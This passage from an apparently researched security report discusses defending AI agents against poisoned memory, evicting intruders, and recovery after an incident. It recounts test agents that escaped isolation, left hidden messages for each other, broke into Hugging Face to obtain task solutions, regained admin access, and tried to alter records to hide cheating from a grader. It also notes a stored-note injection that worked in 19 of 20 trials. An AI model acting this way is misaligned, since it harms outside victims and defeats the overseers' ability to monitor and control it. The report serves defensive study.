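where τ(b) is the set of sources recorded when b arrived, and Π(b) is the set of all sources that have contributed to b. The set can grow but never shrink, so an agent can't remove an untrusted source by rewriting or summarising a text.

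Suppose the agent stores a note based on a ticket from a warehouse account. Three weeks later an administrator asks it to set up the nightly check described in that note. The new job's sources are the administrator and the warehouse account. If the warehouse account isn't trusted, the gate refuses the job, even though an administrator requested it. The administrator can still approve that exact job, once, through a separate device that the model can't use.

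The gate is outside the model because warnings given to the model don't work reliably. In a small test, the researchers gave a leading model OpenClaw's security warning and a stored note containing an attacker's web address. The model still set up a scheduled job with that address in 19 of 20 trials.

The paper proves a soundness theorem. Every action the gate lets through either has only trusted sources or has a fresh approval from a trusted owner for exactly that action. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

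- Every time the agent reads or writes relevant data, it goes through one of ten checkpoints.
- The system takes each source label from an authenticated sender, and the model can't edit it.
- The system knows everything that may have influenced an action, and refuses the action if it doesn't.
- Approvals arrive only through the separate, hardware-protected channel.
- Nobody can forge an approval.
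- Each approval works only once, even if two actions start at the same time.
- The digital fingerprint that ties an approval to an action is unique in practice.

An intruder who controls the agent's host could break several of these assumptions at once. Even if they all hold, the theorem doesn't show that an action is harmless, because an intruder may have stolen a trusted account.

The researchers' program passes 42 tests and covers five of the ten checkpoints for one type of action, but they did not measure how many attacks the gate would stop in practice. They planned a later study with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 ordinary tasks to measure lost usefulness. The loss could be large, because an action inherits the sources of everything the model has read in the session. Nearly every repair at Tarnbrook starts with a ticket, so the company would have to trust most of its staff's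 accounts or approve most repairs by hand.

### Do strict limits remove the reason to use an agent?

An agent may be little more useful than a script if a company has to list every server, file and network address before each task and a person has to approve the important steps. The title of Townsend (2026), *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, refers to the same worry among heads of security.

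The way restrictive labels spread gives this objection some support. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 tasks in which agents shared information and no label ever came off. They measured lost usefulness as

loss = tool calls under the restrictive label ÷ all tool calls

The loss depended heavily on how the agents were connected. In systems with more direct links, information passed through fewer agents, so fewer of them picked up the restrictive label. In tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced sensitive data, sending everything through one central agent made the loss about five percentage points higher than in the best possible arrangement. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss, but no arrangement eliminated it. Gregory and colleagues conclude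 that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

The simulation used no language model and counted every call under the restrictive label as lost, although a real rule might allow many of them. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how much work a company would lose.

Two systems try to make restricted agents more useful without giving them more access. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) observes that earlier agents of this kind weren't given the rules they worked under, so they broke rules needlessly. Its system, Prudentia, gives the agent the rules and the current label of its context, so the agent can plan a route that needs fewer approvals. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a rule blocks an action.

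Another reply is that a company can loosen the limits gradually. The Australian agency advises increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. This makes sense for mistakes that show up in use, but it is weaker against a hidden intruder, who may do nothing while the company gains confidence.

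The objection is also weaker for some limits than for others, because they interfere less with the agent's work. A typical ticket at Tarnbrook concerns one server, so removing the agent's rights on the other 299 while it works would rarely cause problems. Using one-hour tokens and removing forgotten agents would also cause little disruption. Strict rules about untrusted text would interfere much more, because reading other people's text is most of this agent's job. Tarnbrook could apply those rules only to payroll, the deployment system and the agent's own memory, and accept more risk on servers that it can easily rebuild.

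## How is an intruder removed, and when can the agent be trusted again?

An organisation evicts an intruder by working out how far the intruder got, saving the evidence, closing every known way in at once, replacing credentials, rebuilding the affected machines and watching for a return. Missing one way back in can undo this work. An agent that ran during the intrusion needs a separate check, because the intruder may still be able to influence it through its notes, scheduled jobs and tokens after the eviction. OpenAI had to clean up twice in July 2026, after its own test agents took over an internal server and then broke into another company.

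### The order of an eviction

Suppose Tarnbrook discovers its intruder 400 days after the break-in, when the maintenance agent has been running for 160 days. The eviction would go roughly like this:

1. Establish the extent. Starting from the first trace, staff list every machine, account and token that the intruder could have used.
2. Preserve evidence. They copy logs, disks and the contents of memory before they change anything.
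3. Cut all known access together. In one planned operation, they disable the intruder's accounts, disconnect the affected machines and block the outside addresses the intruder used.
4. Replace credentials. Working from a machine the intruder never reached, they issue new passwords, tokens and keys.
5. Rebuild. They reinstall the affected systems from clean sources and don't rely on deleting the malicious files they happened to find.
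6. Watch for a return. They monitor the old routes and any attempt to use a cancelled credential.

The order of these steps matters because a restart erases a machine's memory and a rebuild erases its disk. A company that rebuilds too early may never learn how the intruder got in. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) tells organisations to practise collecting disk images, files and memory captures before they need them. Replacing passwords too early can also fail. Velvet Ant's altered login programs recorded new passwords as employees typed them.

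Deciding when to stop investigating is harder. If Tarnbrook disables the first stolen account it finds, the intruder learns about the investigation and can switch to an undiscovered route. But watching quietly for three more weeks gives the intruder more time to steal. Waiting makes more sense against a spy who has copied files slowly for a year than against someone who may be about to encrypt the servers. Tarnbrook can at least pause the agent in the meantime, since a maintenance agent that is offline for a few days looks much less like an investigation than a disabled account does.

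### Why partial removal fails

Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up on network equipment. Tarnbrook could therefore rebuild all 300 servers and still have the intruder on a firewall.

New passwords don't always help either. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that create administrator accounts which keep working after the company changes its passwords.

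Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the odds get worse. If the intruder left five ways back in, and Tarnbrook has a 90% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all five is

0.9⁵ = 59%

This assumes that the five searches are independent, which they won't quite be. Finding one way back in often leads investigators to the next, but several may be on equipment that nobody monitors.

Rebuilding improves these odds because it removes hidden programs whether or not anyone has found them. NIST, NSA and CISA list clean recovery baselines among the ordinary preparations for an incident, and recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. A company can rebuild machines that have to last longer on a schedule. If Tarnbrook rebuilt every server from clean sources every 90 days, a malicious program would survive for at most 90 days, even if nobody noticed it. The intruder could still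 put it back from a router or hide it in the template for new servers, so Tarnbrook would need to rebuild routers and templates from clean sources too.

### Which backups are clean?

Suppose Tarnbrook keeps backups for 30 days and the intruder entered 122 days ago, the median stay Mandiant reported for spies in 2025. The oldest backup was made 92 days after the intruder entered, so no backup is a safe recovery point for a system the intruder could reach.

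The number of days of clean backups is the retention period minus the days since the intruder entered, or zero if that is negative.

| Backups kept for | Entry 14 days ago | Entry 122 days ago | Entry 393 days ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 days | None | None |
| 180 days | 166 days | 58 days | None |
| One year | 351 days | 243 days | None |
| Two years | 716 days | 608 days | 337 days |

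Backups from before the intruder's entry keep expiring while the company investigates. With 180-day retention and an entry 122 days ago, only 58 days of clean backups remain, and all of them would be deleted during a two-month investigation. Tarnbrook should therefore stop deleting old backups as soon as it suspects an intruder. It should also leave a margin, because the real entry may be earlier than the oldest trace.

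A backup made after the intruder got in is still useful for restoring data. For example, staff can install a fresh copy of the payroll program from its supplier and then load last week's payroll records into it. They would have to check the records for tampering, but they wouldn't be reinstalling the intruder's software.

The backups also have to survive the attack. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backup systems and delete backups from cloud storage, leaving victims to pay the ransom or rebuild. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the company's main directory of accounts, on storage that nobody can alter. In tests by Chen and colleagues, restoring from backups that the agent couldn't reach recovered its stored state every time.

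### What an agent adds to the work

Since no backup of Tarnbrook's agent predates the break-in, staff have to check the agent part by part.

| Part | What the intruder may have left | What Tarnbrook can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | False notes, and later notes that repeat them | Start with an empty memory and re-enter only facts that staff have checked |
| Instructions and settings | A changed rule or start-up setting | Reinstall a reviewed version from outside the agent's reach |
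| Schedules | Jobs that run without the agent | List the jobs on every server and cancel those without a known owner |
| Tokens and keys | Copies in the intruder's hands | Cancel and reissue them, including the keys that sign tokens |
| Tools | An altered deployment tool | Reinstall each tool from its supplier |
| Past changes | New accounts, wider permissions or disabled logging | Review the record of changes, starting with the most dangerous kinds |

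It is easy to forget to replace signing keys when removing an intruder. Systems accept tokens signed with a valid key, so an intruder who has copied the key can make new tokens after the company has cancelled all the old ones. Cancelling tokens also interrupts work. Drift's customers, for example, had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce.

Checking the agent's past changes is probably the largest job. If the agent made 20 changes a day for 160 days, it made 3,200. At ten minutes each, one person would need 533 hours to check them, or about 13 working weeks. Tarnbrook could start with changes to accounts, permissions, logging and backups, and with any change that began with a ticket from an account the intruder controlled. If these are 5% of the total, the first pass would cover 160 changes and take about 27 hours.

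This works only if the records exist. With 90 days of logs, Tarnbrook could trace the latest 1,800 changes to a ticket but not the first 1,400. To check those, it would have to compare each server with a standard configuration, or rebuild the server. The agent also deploys code, so the code staff would use for the rebuild may contain one of the agent's changes.

If the company wipes the memory, it loses five months of the agent's notes. That loss seems acceptable in most cases, because reviewing the notes one by one is slow and may not reveal the false ones. A short list of facts that technicians have confirmed would replace much of what was useful in them.

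### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their safeguards. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages.

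Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on OpenAI's package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
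| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the server offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about its own network leads OpenAI to investigate |
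| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

**Hugging Face's clean-up.** Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour over four and a half days, according to the company's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The daily count rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The total includes the agents' preparations on another company's systems, and they spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network.

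Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a system that uses a language model to sort security signals detected the intrusion from several weak signals taken together. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the system didn't mark the alert as critical or page the on-call team immediately, and the company lost valuable time.

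Staff then shut down the vulnerable service, cut off the agents' access, closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. They also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, which was wise because a routine search of the logs had found only a fraction of the exposed ones. The agents had set up programs across 11 servers that could return after someone deleted individual copies, and had registered outside devices on the company's private network 181 times. They had also obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system, which is a good reason to plan an eviction on a separate channel.

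The damage was limited. The agents read five customers' datasets that seemed connected to the tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software.

AI also helped with the investigation. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test their AI tools on real malicious files before an incident and to keep a local model ready.

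On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that somebody had administrator control of the package server. In their first clean-up, they took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had identified. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, but less than two days later agents used it to reach the internet again.

The responders followed several steps of a proper eviction but underestimated the extent of the incident. An internal team had noticed agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was. They treated the incident mostly as a flaw in one server. The agents then found another flaw in the same software.

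Rebuilding the server also left the models unchanged. The research agents that started the second message board had trained during the weeks the first one existed, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of unauthorised communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the rebuild had wiped the old messages, so the agents didn't need them to start the second board. Tarnbrook would face this problem only if it trained its own model on records from the period of the intrusion, in which case clearing the agent's memory would not be enough.

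**OpenAI's second clean-up.** On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator rights. They could make a new credential at any time, so they didn't need a hidden program on the server.

OpenAI's second response went much further. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then stopped the test altogether, began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage, and removed the package server from that research environment. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down every workload that used the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. If the developer of the models can miss a running version for six days, an ordinary company should expect its first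 list of agents to be incomplete.

Most of this information comes from the two companies themselves. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR (2026) and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. The account of what the agents did is therefore better supported than the claim that the new controls will work.

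### Conditions for resuming work

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has one practice for the recovery stage, which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. Strengthening is important because a company that only restores its old controls will have the same ones that failed.

The agencies' practices for preparing an agent's environment work well as a list of what to verify:

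- The agent can reach only the systems and information its tasks require.
- It runs on single-use infrastructure where possible, and can communicate with other agents only through the intended channels.
- A written policy sets out the response to defined scenarios, and software enforces it automatically.
- Staff can block or end the agent's activity quickly.
- People and AI systems have attacked the controls in tests.

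The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. OpenAI's restart on 7 July illustrates the risk, because the company had closed the weakness it knew about, but the same agents went back to the same impossible tasks on a server that still had other flaws.

OpenAI now decides case by case whether a model may run again, and sets conditions on its environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. It is also deciding in advance who can approve a restart. If its security, safety and research staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert about an agent is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the agent running, which seems right after an incident.

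Tarnbrook's case differs in one respect, because the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes an agent that an intruder redirected. Strong containment would also limit the harm from a redirected agent, but it would not show that the intruder has gone. So Tarnbrook also needs to finish removing the intruder, rebuild the agent under a new identity, and explain or undo any suspicious changes the agent made.

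The company could then bring the agent back in stages. For the first weeks, the agent might only suggest repairs for technicians to carry out. Next, it could make changes to one group of servers that are easy to rebuild. It would regain access to payroll last, if at all.

A quiet week after an eviction is weak evidence that the intruder is gone. The program in the Russian healthcare network opened one of its outside connections for only an hour a week, and in Kaspersky's long cases the attackers alternated between active and inactive periods. Tarnbrook should probably watch for months. Even then, its only evidence will be a longer quiet period, and somebody will have to decide how long is enough to restore each of the agent's permissions.

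### What the other victims get

An agent can harm people who never chose to use it. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving victims exposed.

The criticism is partly fair, because all ten practices are voluntary. But three of them involve outsiders: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

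The Hugging Face case suggests that victims need a record of what the agents did as well as a notice. Hugging Face discovered, stopped and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed much of what happened from logs they retrieved from an outside system the agents had taken over. OpenAI had its own records of the agents' actions, and a victim who received such records on the first day would know much sooner which credentials to replace. If Tarnbrook's agent damaged a customer's system, the most useful thing Tarnbrook could send the customer would be a full list of the agent's actions there.

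Victims may also want someone held accountable. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law. Operators are unlikely to volunteer complete records quickly if those records could support a prosecution, so voluntary guidance may not get victims the records they need.

### How fast does the response have to be?

Kutscher reports a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-off to another. The time is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's malware or connections during the original infection. Defenders may have longer than 22 seconds to react, since the figure doesn't measure how long the second group takes to do damage. It isn't a measure of AI either. The hand-offs still matter, because 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an earlier break-in by someone else, twice the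 share of the year before.

AI also speeds up the work after a break-in. Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which the attacker left the detailed work to AI agents that adjusted their plans as they went. The operation took ten hours, and the agents left behind an 80-page audit of the victim's weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, gives an estimate of about two weeks for people to do the same work. If that means 80 working hours, the agents were about eight times as fast.

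CISA issued its November alert because it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used frameworks that automate parts of an intrusion with AI agents. The victims include federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Switzerland, Italy and Germany have published similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

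Yet CISA also says that these frameworks don't change attackers' tactics or the weaknesses they target. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, similarly says that the Hugging Face intrusion used familiar techniques, was loud, and was caught by existing detections. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, likewise describes attackers with these frameworks as giving up stealth for speed.

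If that is right, a persistent intruder and an AI-run attack are nearly opposite problems, and better versions of ordinary defences would deal with much of the second. McKerchar considers stealth the open question. There is no public collection of stealthy attacks to train a model on, and in McKerchar's view nothing in the usual training rewards a model for not getting caught. OpenAI's later findings weaken that last point, because some of its models did have a reason to hide. They tried to erase or alter records so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. The attempts OpenAI observed didn't affect the logs its monitors use.

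Although Sophos sells detection software and so has an interest in this reading, the record mostly supports it. Alarms went off at both companies, but Hugging Face's alert didn't wake anyone, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. Lorica therefore suggests measuring the time from detection to containment. At the 11 July pace of about 320 actions an hour, the agents could have taken nearly 1,000 more actions during a three-hour wait for approval.

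CISA advises organisations to name people who may carry out containment measures that the organisation has approved and tested in advance. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI gives similar advice. In the same article, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos points out that someone who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility also has to know what they can disconnect without cutting off the water.

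Responding quickly can conflict with a careful eviction, because an automatic response may warn a hidden intruder before anyone knows how many ways back in the intruder has. Tarnbrook could partly address this by sorting its measures in advance by how much disruption each would cause if taken by mistake. Pausing the maintenance agent delays some repairs, so whoever is on call should be able to do it without asking. Disconnecting payroll or resetting every password is much more disruptive and reveals more to the intruder, so those decisions can wait for the people who know how far the investigation has got, unless someone is already destroying data.
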